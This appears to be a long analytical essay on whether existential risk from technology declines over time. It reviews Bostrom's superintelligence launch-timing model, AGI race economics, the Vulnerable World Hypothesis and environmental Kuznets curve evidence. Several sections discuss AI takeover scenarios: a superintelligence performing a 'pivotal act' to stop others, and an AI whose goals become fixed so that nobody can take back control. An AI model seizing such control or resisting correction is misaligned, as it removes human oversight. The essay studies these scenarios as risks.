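Suppose each doubling of technology carries a 1% chance of catastrophe. After 69 doublings, half of all civilizations are gone. A doubling takes about 35 years at 2% growth and about four years at 20% growth, so faster growth brings each risk sooner, but the total risk depends only on the number of doublings. A civilization that keeps doubling its technology forever eventually perishes. When γ is above 1, Jones's planner avoids this by stopping technological growth at some finite level, because people are by then so rich that another doubling isn't worth the risk.

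The view that AI is a danger passed through once holds only if the risk falls with each doubling. If the first doubling carries a 1% risk and each later one carries 30% less than the one before, the risks add up to only about 3.3%, and most civilizations can go on advancing forever. Shulman and Bostrom explain such a fall by suggesting that aligned AI would supervise later experiments, checking each one for danger beforehand. If nobody can make those checks, developing superintelligence is just one more risk in a continuing series.

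### When to launch superintelligence

Bostrom rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, and his 2026 paper works out the timing of the risky operation that he prefers as an analogy. He considers only the interests of people alive today. Without superintelligence, he assumes, they live another 40 years on average. With it, medicine could keep their yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching raises their life expectancy as long as

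(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the chance that the launch kills everyone. The inequality holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

People could also wait while researchers make the launch safer. Bostrom supposes that safety work removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk each year. Every year of waiting costs some people their chance of a much longer life, because about 2.5% of them die. Waiting is worthwhile while the risk is high and falling fast, but each year's improvement gets smaller in absolute terms. His formula implies that the best time to launch comes when the risk has fallen to

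(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ is the rate after a successful one, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. The starting risk affects how long people wait, but not the risk they finally accept.

| Launch risk removed each year | Risk at which it is best to launch | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
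| 1% | 69% or less | none | none |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years | 8 months |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 2.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years | 1.3 years |

The longest waits come at moderate rates of progress, because very slow progress makes waiting pointless and very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary. Discounting later years of life by 3% a year lengthens the waits, while a better quality of life after the launch mostly shortens them.

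A steady rate of progress is unrealistic, so Bostrom also divides the time before launch into phases. In Phase 1, nobody has yet built a system capable enough to launch, and researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Phase 2 begins once such a system exists. Progress is very rapid for some weeks or months (2a), because researchers can test the real system and use it in their work. It stays fast for perhaps a year (2b), drops back to about the Phase 1 rate for several years (2c), then becomes very slow (2d).

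In this version, the best plan is often to pause for some months or a few years after the system exists. In many cases it is also best to hurry through Phase 1 to reach the period when safety work is most productive. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In a further version, researchers don't know how dangerous the system is and test it repeatedly. Launching early if it keeps passing and late if it keeps failing does better than fixing a date in advance.

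All this depends on whether someone can pause at the right moment. Bostrom notes that the leading developer is currently only months ahead, and that a government pause could push development into secret or military programs. He doesn't base a policy recommendation on the calculations alone.

Much of the case for haste comes from counting only people now alive, whose ordinary deaths weigh against waiting. Bostrom cites a simple model by Binder (2021) that instead weighs the launch against existential risk from other sources. Suppose that other risk is 0.1% a year, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, and safety work removes 10% of the launch risk each year. Someone who wants only to maximise humanity's chance of survival should then wait until the launch risk is about 0.9%, compared with 19% in Bostrom's table. Starting from 50%, that takes about 38 years. This comparison favours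 waiting, because it assumes that safety work keeps up its pace for decades.

Bostrom's numbers are also weak evidence on whether the danger ends. He treats the launch as a single event and assumes that mortality stays low after a success. If a successful launch instead left a 0.1% chance each year of a later AI catastrophe that killed everyone, life expectancy would fall from 1,400 years to about 580, but the highest acceptable launch risk would fall only from 97% to 93%. People alive today would still gain more than 500 years of life on average, although humanity's long-run chance of survival would be zero.

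### One transition or several

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit doubts that there will be a single moment of launch. In *Cyborg Periods* (2023), he argues that AI will overtake people at different times in different kinds of work. Each kind may have two transitions. In the first, teams of people and AI start to outperform either alone, which begins what he calls the cyborg period. In the second, the human contribution becomes negligible. Chess has gone through both, but Kulveit is more concerned with work that brings power, such as AI research, persuasion, long-term planning and the coordination of large groups.

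The order of these transitions could affect how dangerous they are. If AI improves coordination first, people might use fairly limited systems to negotiate rules for stronger ones. If it speeds up AI research first, stronger systems might arrive before anyone has agreed on rules. Kulveit expects people to make the key decisions during the cyborg periods, when they have both powerful help and influence, and it may be too late to change course afterwards.

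Several transitions don't by themselves mean that risk stays high. If five kinds of work each go through two transitions, and each transition carries a 2% risk, the total risk is about 18%. If nothing dangerous follows, the time of perils lasts longer but still ends, and the 82% of civilizations that survive are as safe as if they had passed through one transition with an 18% risk. Kulveit's argument is a stronger objection to the idea of a single well-timed pause, because a pause before one transition may come after another has already changed who holds power.

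A permanent rise in the hazard rate caused by AI would be worse for the view that the danger is passed through once. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) treats this possibility separately from a sudden AI catastrophe. In one version, the hazard rate rises in proportion to the logarithm of consumption, so steady economic growth adds the same amount to it every year. In another, the hazard rate rises with consumption but stays below a ceiling. Catastrophe is eventually certain in both versions, even if the ceiling is very low. Both are assumptions, not measurements, but risk can fall permanently only if both are wrong.

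### Who keeps everyone else safe

Aligning one superintelligence doesn't stop somebody else from building a misaligned one. *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* therefore argues that either the first superintelligence must perform a "pivotal act", a decisive step that prevents others from building dangerous AI, or governments must keep regulating everyone else. Indefinite regulation turns the problem back into a state risk, because safety lasts only as long as enforcement does. The essay adds that if governments could permanently deny everyone access to advanced AI, they would remove the danger without solving alignment.

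Permanent enforcement needs permanent power, which people might abuse. Ord describes a "world in chains", which *AI acceleration* summarises as a global totalitarian regime that uses surveillance and indoctrination to make resistance impossible. If such a regime lasted forever, it would itself be an existential catastrophe. Suppose enforcement removes a 1% risk of catastrophe per century but has a 20% chance of becoming such a regime. For the first 22 centuries, a civilization without enforcement is more likely to have avoided both the catastrophe and the regime. After that, a civilization with enforcement is more likely to have avoided both, because its chance stays at 80% while the other's keeps falling.

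*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, objects to safety measures that hand more control to a "good" AI, reduce competition between AI developers, or keep advanced AI for a chosen few. It doesn't reject all restrictions, but argues that a future under the control of AI or a small unelected group would be bad even if people were well off. This worry applies to pausing AI as well as to launching superintelligence quickly, since, as Bostrom points out, the apparatus needed to enforce a pause could push the world toward totalitarianism.

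One answer is to spread the power out. In the discussion after Shulman's comment, one commenter suggested that states could sign binding treaties enforced by AI systems that all the parties had built or inspected together, so that no single government would control enforcement. Kulveit's version is a "dominant coalition" strong enough to enforce safety.

The online essay *pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* also argues for action by many institutions together over a pivotal act by one institution. A laboratory planning to impose its will on the world would have trouble trusting its own staff, because someone willing to override everyone else for the greater good might do the same to their colleagues. A process shared among institutions and states can also change the world piece by piece rather than all at once.

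A commenter on *pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* replied that "safer" can mean less likely to cause a disaster or less likely to be followed by one. When American regulators blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the risk that a test would do harm but didn't make the country safer from the virus. Similarly, a slow agreement among many states may do no damage itself and still come too late to stop somebody else's AI from causing a disaster.

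Joint enforcement also requires inspectors who can tell whether an AI system will do what its builders promised, including in untested situations. Shared control makes it harder for one government to misuse the system, but it doesn't protect against a fault that every inspector has missed.

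## The view that advanced technology keeps the danger high

People who expect the danger to pass usually say that technology causes it. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad points out that future technology will probably be far more powerful than today's, so the same reasoning suggests that later centuries will be even riskier. Anyone who expects risk to fall has to explain why humanity will soon become much better at managing the technology it invents.

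This shifts the burden of proof, but it doesn't show that risk will stay high. Technology includes vaccines as well as pathogens, and no known law determines whether the protective or the dangerous technologies will prevail. The historical record is also inconclusive. If existential risk was negligible for thousands of centuries and then jumped in 1945, permanently high risk would also be a break with the past.

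Technological maturity could raise or lower the danger. A civilization that has discovered nearly everything it can would face few surprising inventions, so transition risk should disappear. But it would also permanently know how to make every weapon that physics allows, which is a state risk.

Thorstad considers three reasons humanity might become safer (wisdom, wealth and space settlement) and finds none of them good enough. In a footnote, he mentions a fourth possibility, that AI ends the time of perils by putting civilization under a single entity able to manage the risks. He sets it aside because he thinks the questions it raises are too difficult to address in one paper. So even if he is right about everything else, he hasn't answered Bostrom's argument or the part of Shulman's that relies on aligned AI.

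### Wisdom

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wise enough to handle its own power. Thorstad objects that neither explains what this wisdom would involve or why we should expect it soon. Bostrom once suggested that an optimist might expect humanity's "sanity level" to rise this century, as prejudices recede and people get used to thinking about global risks. Thorstad finds that believable, but thinks the change would be far too small to make the danger go away.

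Ord's version is more ambitious. He treats humanity as a young agent that could acquire "civilizational virtues", such as patience and unity, even if individual people change little. Thorstad tries to estimate how much unity could help. If a country with 5% of the world's population merged with all the others, its government would be responsible for 20 times as many people. Preventing extinction would then matter at most 20 times as much to that government, which Thorstad thinks is orders of magnitude too little.

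Only China and India are that large. Britain has under 1% of the world's people, so for a British government the factor would be more than 100. A government that cares twenty times as much about risk also won't necessarily cut it twentyfold, because the reduction depends on how much safety costs.

Thorstad accepts that institutions can help counter impatience, and some countries already have commissioners who speak for future generations. But he doubts that such institutions could persuade impatient people to make great sacrifices for the distant future, because voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are.

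### Wealth

Thorstad calls the existential risk Kuznets curve one of the best arguments for a time of perils. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe they have answered his main technical objection by treating technology, rather than consumption, as the source of danger.

Ord also doubts that a society can always buy safety, and changing the source of the danger doesn't answer this doubt. If an asteroid were on course for Earth, extra workers could stockpile food, but only new technology could deflect it. The same technology could steer an asteroid toward Earth, so Ord thinks developing it would be a bad idea. If safety technologies could often also be used to cause harm, a society might not get safer by putting all the gains from new technology into safety, though Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume it would.

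Asteroids are a weak example, though, because natural risks are very small. People can also choose not to build the deflector, and in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model this restraint is a sacrifice for safety. Research that makes a virus more dangerous in order to prepare a vaccine is a harder case, because people are exposed to some risk whether or not they do the research.

### Settling other planets

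Sagan thought that every surviving civilization has to become spacefaring, and the astronomer Milan Ćirković has defended the idea at length. Elon Musk gives it as one of his main reasons for wanting to settle Mars. Thorstad agrees that settlements would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are very unlikely to strike two planets in quick succession. But eliminating natural risk would lower Ord's estimate of existential risk this century only from about 16.67% to 16.66%.

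The space argument holds only if settlements fail independently. Suppose ten settlements each have a 20% chance of perishing in any century. If these chances are independent, all ten perish in the same century only about once in ten million centuries, and otherwise survivors can resettle the places that were lost. But if there is also a 1% chance per century of a disaster that reaches all ten, the total risk is about 1% per century. Thorstad thinks engineered pathogens and misaligned AI could reach every settlement, at least within the Solar System.

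Distance might eventually protect people even from these dangers. Ćirković notes that if nothing travels faster than light, a civilization spread over many light years could have years to prepare for a catastrophe elsewhere. Thorstad replies that such a civilization is many millennia away. At a risk of one in six per century, only about 3% of civilizations would survive even the first 2,000 years.

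### When destruction becomes cheap

Bostrom, who expects an aligned superintelligence to make humanity safer, also made one of the best-known arguments that technology won't do so by itself. His 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, and none has destroyed the civilization that drew it. Bostrom thinks much of this is luck. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories. If anyone had been able to set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery, cities might not have survived the discovery.

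The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless society changes in certain ways. Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | How devastation happens | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1, "easy nukes" | Individuals or small groups gain the power to cause mass destruction, and a few of them want to use it | Nuclear explosives made from household materials |
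| Type-2a, "safe first strike" | Powerful actors can devastate the world and have an incentive to do so | Two states, each able to wipe out the other's weapons by attacking first |
| Type-2b, "worse global warming" | Very many actors each gain from doing slight damage, and the damage adds up | A climate far more sensitive to carbon dioxide than the real one |
| Type-0, "surprising strangelets" | People cause the disaster by accident because nobody knew of the danger | A physics experiment that creates a form of matter that converts all other matter |

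The changes he has in mind would end what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone opposes, the world can't reliably solve problems that require all states to cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilization if they could.

Very effective preventive policing would protect against Type-1 vulnerabilities, and effective global governance would protect against Types 2a and 2b. Bostrom also considers restricting technology and changing what people want, but thinks neither is likely to be enough in general.

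Changing people's motives doesn't help much if a technology is widespread. Suppose one person in ten million would kill everyone if they could. Among 10,000 people with the means to do it, the chance that at least one would is 0.1%. Among 50 million people, it's more than 99%. Halving the proportion to one in 20 million lowers the second figure only to 92%.

This is a problem for the argument from wealth, in which a planner sets the level of restraint for the whole world and makes everyone safer by growing more cautious. With a Type-1 technology, the least cautious person sets that level, so making the average person richer and more careful changes little. The danger also lasts, because people don't forget how to make such a weapon. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate transition risk with Bostrom's urn, but Type-1 vulnerabilities are also state risks.

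The hypothesis is weaker than it may sound. Bostrom counts the death of 15% of the world's population as devastation, and humanity could recover from that. He doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, only that nobody should be confident it is false. Defences can also get cheaper. If air sterilization and early detection spread faster than the tools for making pathogens, 50 million people might know how to make a plague but be unable to start one.

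The hypothesis is also compatible with a time of perils, in which risk would stay high until the world had the necessary policing and governance, and then fall. But better technology alone wouldn't make risk fall, and the policing Bostrom describes includes constant surveillance of everyone, which could help create the permanent totalitarian regime that Ord fears.

### Externalities and rivalry at any income

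Shulman expects humanity to become very safe, but he doesn't think wealth will be the reason. He objects that the planner model treats policy on existential risk as one collective decision, which assumes away nearly all of the problem. A planner acting for the whole world would spend nothing on nuclear weapons. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, it would have invested enough in disease surveillance and protective equipment to stop COVID-19 early. It would also fund far more research on renewable energy and AI safety than governments do today.

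The public-goods problem that Leigh describes between countries also exists within them. Politicians have careers and terms of office to think about, and each voter or donor is a tiny share of the people affected.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formulas give a rough idea of how much harm this could do. Suppose 20 equal countries replace the world planner. Each pays in full for its own precautions but values only the benefit to its own people, a twentieth of the total. If the simulation's other settings stay the same, the countries start making sacrifices for safety about 135 years from now instead of 25, and the hazard rate peaks at about 1.6% a year instead of 0.18%. The rate still falls after that, eventually by the same 0.4% a year, so cumulative risk is finite, but the chance of long-run survival drops from 65% to roughly 2%.

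So in this model risk still falls, but externalities delay the fall until far too late for most civilizations. The calculation also suggests that Thorstad is too quick to dismiss unity. If these 20 countries acted as one, that alone would raise their chance of survival from 2% to 65%.

Rivalry between countries could be more dangerous than neglect. The 20 countries in this example all become more cautious as they get richer, but a country that fears conquest, as in Shulman's objection, may not. Its security depends on being stronger than its rivals, and it gains no advantage over them when everyone's income doubles.

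Shulman adds that if the world solved these problems, which he hopes AI-enforced treaties will help it do, it could clearly have both very low risk and high consumption.

### Racing for a prize that may be worth less than nothing

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model rivalry between AI companies in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a working paper for the US National Bureau of Economic Research. The companies compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people at a wide range of intellectual work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of building AGI first, while safety makes a catastrophe less likely if it wins.

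If the industry's total resources are fixed, dividing them among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Once there are more than a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though the danger of building AGI outweighs the benefit to the firm that builds it.

A simplified example shows how this can be rational. Suppose that building AGI safely is worth 100 to the firm that gets there first, a catastrophe would cost every firm 300, and whoever wins has a 30% chance of causing one. The value of winning is then

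0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20.

A firm with no rivals would leave AGI alone and get zero. But if a rival will build it anyway, a firm that stays out expects −0.3 × 300, or −90. Racing gives it an expected −20, so it races. Dziuda gives the same explanation in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. A catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. According to the article, this may also help explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while investing billions in it.

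Making the catastrophe worse doesn't change the firm's choice. If the loss were 3,000 instead of 300, winning would be worth −830 and staying out −900, so the firm would still be 70 better off racing. Every competitor would suffer the catastrophe whoever caused it, so it cancels out of the comparison and deters nobody. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches this result in a model of when to deploy AGI. The paper also cites earlier work by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, who found that a higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient, so they invest less in preventing it.

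When fewer than a critical number of firms are racing to build AGI, giving every firm more resources lowers the risk that AGI causes a catastrophe, because the firms can do more safety work alongside their work on speed. When there are more firms than that, extra resources raise the risk. AGI arrives sooner in both cases. The risk likely rises in a crowded race because firms there would rather AGI came later, which gives each of them some reason to hold back. When their rivals have more resources, AGI will come soon whatever any one firm does, so holding back achieves less.

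This complicates the claim that richer societies are safer. Growth may make AI developers more careful if the money goes to a few of them, but it may make the race more dangerous if the same money is spread among many. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues treat a dangerous race as avoidable. If one company can credibly commit to going more slowly, its rivals have reason to slow down too. Mergers or a cautious public project could also reduce the risk in some circumstances.

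In other models, fear of disaster can deter firms from racing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a result by Fudenberg and Koh on two firms that face a common risk of disaster and choose how fast to advance. The firms can race perpetually if the risk is low, but not if it is high. In the example above, a firm gains nothing by staying out because its rival builds AGI regardless. If the rival would also stop, staying out is worth zero, which is better than −20, and a worse catastrophe makes stopping more attractive. Stopping together requires each firm to know what the other is doing, and Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to hold back.

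### If the danger grows with the economy

Growiec and Prettner also consider what might happen after the race, when AI makes the important decisions and people can no longer intervene. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, they argue that competition could lead to this even if machines never rebel. A company or army that keeps slow human decision-makers may lose to one that doesn't, so people may feel forced to hand over control even if they would rather keep it.

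An AI in charge of the economy might at first look after people well and still cause harm that builds up as the economy grows. Growiec and Prettner mention pollutants that turn out to be lethal, a greater chance of someone releasing a bioweapon, and the loss of purpose in a world where nobody needs human work. In the version where the hazard rate rises with the logarithm of consumption, it is

δ = ε log C,

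where C is consumption as a multiple of the minimum people need to survive, and ε sets how strongly consumption raises the risk. If consumption starts at the minimum and grows at a steady rate g, the hazard rate after t years is εgt, which rises without limit. The chance of surviving that long is exp(−εgt²/2), and humanity's average remaining lifespan is

√(π / 2εg).

Suppose ε is 0.001 and consumption grows by 30% a year, a rate some economists think advanced AI could achieve. After 50 years, the hazard rate is 1.5% a year and 69% of civilizations survive. After 100 years, the hazard rate is 3% a year and 22% survive. The average lifespan is 72 years, compared with 229 years if consumption grows by 3% a year.

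Faster growth made long-run survival more likely in the planner model, but in this one, growing ten times faster cuts the civilization's average lifespan from 229 years to 72. The civilization still ends up richer, doubling its consumption about 31 times on average, compared with 10 times at the slower rate. In both models, faster growth moves a civilization through each level of wealth more quickly, but in this one, greater wealth does not make it safer.

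In the other version, the hazard rate has a ceiling:

δ = m(1 − e^(−ζ(C−1))).

Here m is the ceiling on the hazard rate, and ζ (zeta, which had a different meaning earlier) determines how quickly the rate approaches that ceiling as consumption grows. Growiec and Prettner set ζ at 0.00005, so the hazard rate reaches half its ceiling when consumption is about 14,000 times the minimum. At 30% growth, an economy that starts from the minimum reaches that level in 32 years. From then on, the danger is close to a constant state risk. With a ceiling of 0.01% a year, civilization would last about 10,000 years on average.

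Growiec and Prettner then calculate the highest ceiling on yearly existential risk that a planner would accept in return for growth of 30% a year, if the alternative is growth of 1.75% with no existential risk. With a discount rate of 3% and γ at 1.5, that ceiling is about 0.009% a year. With γ at 1, it is about 1.7%, nearly 190 times as high. So a γ of 1.5, which makes a rich planner careful in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, would make this planner refuse nearly any lasting danger from AI. But the planner can only refuse before AI has control, because nobody can take control back afterwards.

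These results depend on the AI never spending anything on safety. Growiec and Prettner justify this by assuming that the AI's goals become fixed before anyone realises that growth is dangerous. If people could still correct those goals, Growiec and Prettner would expect the AI to reduce the risk as a human planner would, and the hazard rate would follow the falling half of the Kuznets curve. Their scenario is therefore an argument against giving control to an AI that nobody can correct, not against advanced technology in general.

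For the danger to keep growing, an AI's goal may have to be fixed and also leave out something that people need. An AI whose goal includes keeping people alive could discover that a pollutant is killing them and stop releasing it without a change of goal. Growiec and Prettner think it is easy to leave something out by mistake, because people don't know exactly what they value and keep changing their minds about it as the world changes.

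## Whether pollution falls as countries grow richer

Pollution is the best-documented test of whether wealth reduces harms that fall mostly on others. Economists have decades of data on income and emissions for most countries, and the people who breathe a factory's smoke usually have no say in how it runs. If richer societies reliably cut such harms, there is a precedent for the existential risk Kuznets curve. Shulman's externality objection looks stronger if they cut only the harms they suffer themselves.

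### The first curves

The economists Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger estimated the first environmental Kuznets curves in 1991, during the debate over a free trade agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico. Environmentalists had warned that the resulting growth would make Mexico more polluted. Grossman and Krueger compared air measurements from cities around the world with national income per person, adjusting for the location of each monitoring site, trade and changes over time. According to David Stern's *The environmental Kuznets curve after 25 years* (2015), they found that sulphur dioxide and fine smoke peaked at an income of about $4,000 to $5,000 per person, roughly Mexico's income at the time. Broader measures of suspended dust seemed to decline even in poor countries.

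Grossman and Krueger's second study, *Economic Growth and the Environment* (1994), added measures of oxygen, faecal contamination and heavy metals in rivers. Most indicators got worse at first and then improved, usually before income reached $8,000. To explain such improvements, Dasgupta, Laplante and colleagues (2002) point to cleaner leading industries and more effective regulators, as well as people's growing willingness to pay for a cleaner environment.

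The World Bank popularized the curve in 1992, but in the research behind its report, Nemat Shafik found that only some of ten indicators followed it. Local air pollutants did, peaking at incomes between $3,000 and $4,000. Lack of clean water and sanitation declined steadily as income rose, while river quality got worse and carbon dioxide and household waste per person kept rising.

Most people live below the world's average income, because a few rich countries pull the average up. So even if each country's pollution peaks near that income, global pollution can keep rising. Stern reports simulations from the 1990s that assumed the curve holds and still predicted that global environmental damage would rise for a long time, because so many people's incomes were still rising toward the peak.

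### Why the turning points moved

Economists usually test for the curve with an equation like this:

ln E = a + b₁ ln Y + b₂ (ln Y)²

E is emissions per person, Y is income per person, and a is a starting level that can differ between countries and years. If b₁ is positive and b₂ is negative, emissions rise and then fall, with a peak at

Y = exp(−b₁ / 2b₂).

Small errors in b₁ or b₂ can move this peak a long way. With b₁ at 2, changing b₂ from −0.1 to −0.09 moves the peak from about $22,000 to about $67,000.

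Published estimates of the income at which pollution peaks differ by even more. In 1994 Thomas Selden and Daqing Song used national emissions instead of concentrations measured in cities, and found peaks at incomes between about $7,000 and $13,400. City air can improve while a country's total emissions are still rising, because people and industry crowd into a few cities early in development and spread out later. In 2001 Stern and Michael Common estimated that sulphur emissions peak at $9,000 using rich countries only, and at more than $100,000 using a sample with a wider range of incomes. Other researchers reanalysed an updated version of Grossman and Krueger's data and found that the peaks moved, and sometimes vanished, when they made reasonable changes to the sample or the equation.

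Income and emissions also tend to drift over time, and two drifting series can look related when they aren't. Stern cites an experiment in which researchers generated many unrelated artificial series and ran the usual test on them. They found an "environmental Kuznets curve" in 40% of cases.

The equation also assumes that every country follows a curve of the same shape. Roger Perman and Stern studied sulphur emissions in 74 countries from 1960 to 1990 and found that many had a curve that fell and then rose. If the poor countries in a sample are getting dirtier and the rich ones cleaner, the sample will produce a curve that rises and then falls, but this doesn't show that the poor countries will get cleaner as they grow richer.

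Stern's preferred method compares long-run growth rates across countries, which avoids some of these problems. The table gives results for a country of average income.

| Pollutant | Effect of an extra 1% of income growth | Yearly change if income doesn't grow | Income at which growth starts to reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide emissions | +0.89% | −0.2% (could be zero) | $2.6 million |
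| Sulphur dioxide emissions | +0.85% | −1.0% | $101,000 |
| Fine particles in the air | about zero | −0.2% (could be zero) | $7,000 |

The estimates in the last column are very uncertain, and a peak at $2.6 million per person effectively means no peak. The middle columns are more useful. If this country's income grows by 1% a year, its sulphur emissions fall by about 0.1% a year. If its income grows by 5% a year, they rise by about 3.3%. On this account, extra income by itself still increases pollution in rich countries, but they get cleaner because cleanup methods keep improving and their incomes grow too slowly to cancel the improvement.

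That counts against the argument from wealth, but not decisively. Some of the yearly improvement comes from regulation, and voters may have demanded the regulation because they were already rich. Stern's method can't separate this indirect effect of wealth from the rest of the yearly improvement.

### Carbon dioxide since 2020

*Economic development, carbon emissions and climate policies* (Bettarelli, Furceri and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys covering about 200 articles, roughly 80% of which support the curve. But about 40% of the articles look at a single country, and a quarter of those are about China. The 80% figure also deserves caution because a test for the curve finds it in 40% of unrelated data.

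Reviews of why the results differ give less support to the idea that pollution eventually falls as countries grow richer. *Economic growth and environmental quality*, a 2007 meta-analysis of 588 estimates, found that the data and methods affected whether pollution appeared to rise and then fall with income. It found no support for this pattern in greenhouse gases. A 2021 update still described widely conflicting results. Suproń, in *Environmental pollution and economic growth in the European Union countries* (2025), drew on about 1,250 publications and concluded that the relationship varies with trade, energy use and the statistical method. Recent estimates of the income at which carbon dioxide emissions peak range from under $5,000 per person to over $40,000.

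Bettarelli and colleagues' own estimate of the turning point, the income at which pollution starts to fall, is about $25,000, based on 191 countries between 1989 and 2022. Advanced economies such as the United States and France turned at about $35,000 to $50,000, while the turning points for poorer countries are between $5,000 and $18,000. If people cleaned up only once they reached a certain level of wealth, poorer countries would turn at about the same income as richer ones. Their much lower turning points suggest that poorer countries can copy technology and rules that richer countries paid to develop.

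In *World economies' progress in decoupling from CO2 emissions*, Freire-González, Padilla Rosa and Raymond (2024) test how emissions change with income without assuming that they first rise and then fall. They split each country's history into shorter periods, some beginning as early as 1822, and run 932 regressions to see whether emissions rose or fell with income in each period. By 2018, emissions were falling as income grew in 49 countries, but not in the other 115. Most European countries were in the first group, and most African, Asian and American countries were in the second. The link between income and emissions is weakening worldwide, but it is still positive.

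Total CO2 emissions are still growing. Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects 38.2 billion tonnes from fossil fuels in 2026, down 0.4% from 2025. It attributes the fall partly to solar and wind power and partly to the oil shock that followed the Iran conflict. The fall is within the margin of error, which Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions* (2026) gives as a 1.5% fall to a 0.6% rise. Deforestation and other changes in land use bring the projected total to 43.3 billion tonnes, up from 42.8 billion in 2025. Katz-Rosene's *Humanity on track to emit more CO2 in 2026 than ever before* (2026) notes that this would be the highest annual total ever.

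### Which harms fell

The other major pollutants have done much better than carbon dioxide.

| Pollutant | Where the harm falls | Change in the world total |
|---|---|---|
| Lead in petrol | Mostly near roads | From almost universal in the 1970s to none in ordinary road fuel since 2021 |
| Sulphur dioxide | Up to hundreds of kilometres away | Roughly halved since about 1980 |
| Ozone-depleting gases | Worldwide | Production down by about 99% since the late 1980s |
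| Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels | Worldwide, for centuries | Up by about two thirds since 1990 |

Sulphur emissions per person have fallen by roughly 70%, partly because the population has nearly doubled. Fossil carbon dioxide emissions per person have risen only slightly since 1990, from about 4.3 tonnes to 4.6, but the climate responds to total emissions.

Pollution looks different when measured in deaths rather than tonnes. When Algeria sold the last leaded petrol for cars in 2021, the United Nations Environment Programme estimated that ending its use worldwide would prevent more than 1.2 million early deaths a year, or about 15 per 100,000 people. No comparable count exists for carbon dioxide because most of its harm is decades away.

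Between 1990 and 2019, deaths from household air pollution fell while deaths from outdoor air pollution rose. A family that cooks over wood or dung breathes most of the smoke itself, so it has a reason to buy a cleaner stove once it can afford one. Outdoor pollution comes from many sources and drifts over everyone, so cleaning up one source mostly benefits other people. The Global Burden of Disease study estimates deaths by cause for every country. Its 2019 edition attributes about 4.4 million deaths to household smoke in 1990 and 2.3 million in 2019, a fall from 82 to 30 per 100,000 people. Over the same years, deaths from outdoor particles rose from about 2 million to 4.1 million, or from 38 to 53 per 100,000.

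Much of the increase in deaths from outdoor pollution comes from ageing, because older people are more likely to die of heart and lung disease, and the age-adjusted death rate is roughly flat. Newer estimates for 2023 are about 2.8 million deaths from household smoke and 4.9 million from outdoor particles, though changes in method make them hard to compare with the older series. Even so, deaths per person from household smoke, a private harm, fell by more than half in three decades, while those from outdoor particles, a shared harm, did not.

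### What brought the falls about

An industry can pollute less by producing less, by shifting towards cleaner products, or by making each product more cleanly. *Why is Pollution from U.S. Manufacturing Declining?* (Shapiro and Walker, 2018) separates these causes for American manufacturing, where air pollution fell by 60% between 1990 and 2008, or about 5% a year, while output grew substantially. Nearly all the fall came from making the same products with less pollution.

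Shapiro and Walker then built a model of firms and trade to find out why factories did this. Most pollution rules aren't taxes, so they calculated an "implicit tax", the charge per unit of pollution that would have led firms to behave as they did. It doubled over the period. This tightening of regulation accounts for most of the fall in pollution, more than changes in productivity and trade, and in a 2015 version of the study they put its share at 75% or more.

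So American factories didn't become clean mainly by moving dirty production abroad. Stern reaches a similar conclusion from several other studies, which find that offshoring had at most a weak effect on rich countries' emissions. Figures on the pollution embodied in imports can suggest offshoring where there is none. Suppose two countries sell each other $100 million of identical car parts, and making them emits 1,000 tonnes in the richer country and 3,000 in the poorer one. The richer country is now a net importer of 2,000 tonnes of pollution, although it makes as many parts as it uses. If offshoring had explained the fall in pollution, the fall would be no precedent for catastrophic risk, because moving dangerous work abroad would not make anyone safe from a disaster that reaches everyone.

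Regulation worked partly because substitutes were cheap. Refiners could raise the octane of petrol without lead, and American carmakers needed unleaded fuel from the mid-1970s because lead ruined the catalytic converters they had to fit to meet new rules. Power stations could switch to low-sulphur coal or wash the sulphur out of their smoke. These methods then spread. The United States has cut sulphur dioxide emissions by more than 90% since 1970. China's emissions peaked around 2006, when its income per person was roughly a quarter of what America's had been at its own peak, and have since fallen by more than two thirds. Stern notes that many poor countries had also cut the lead in their petrol by the early 1990s, although they varied much more than rich ones.

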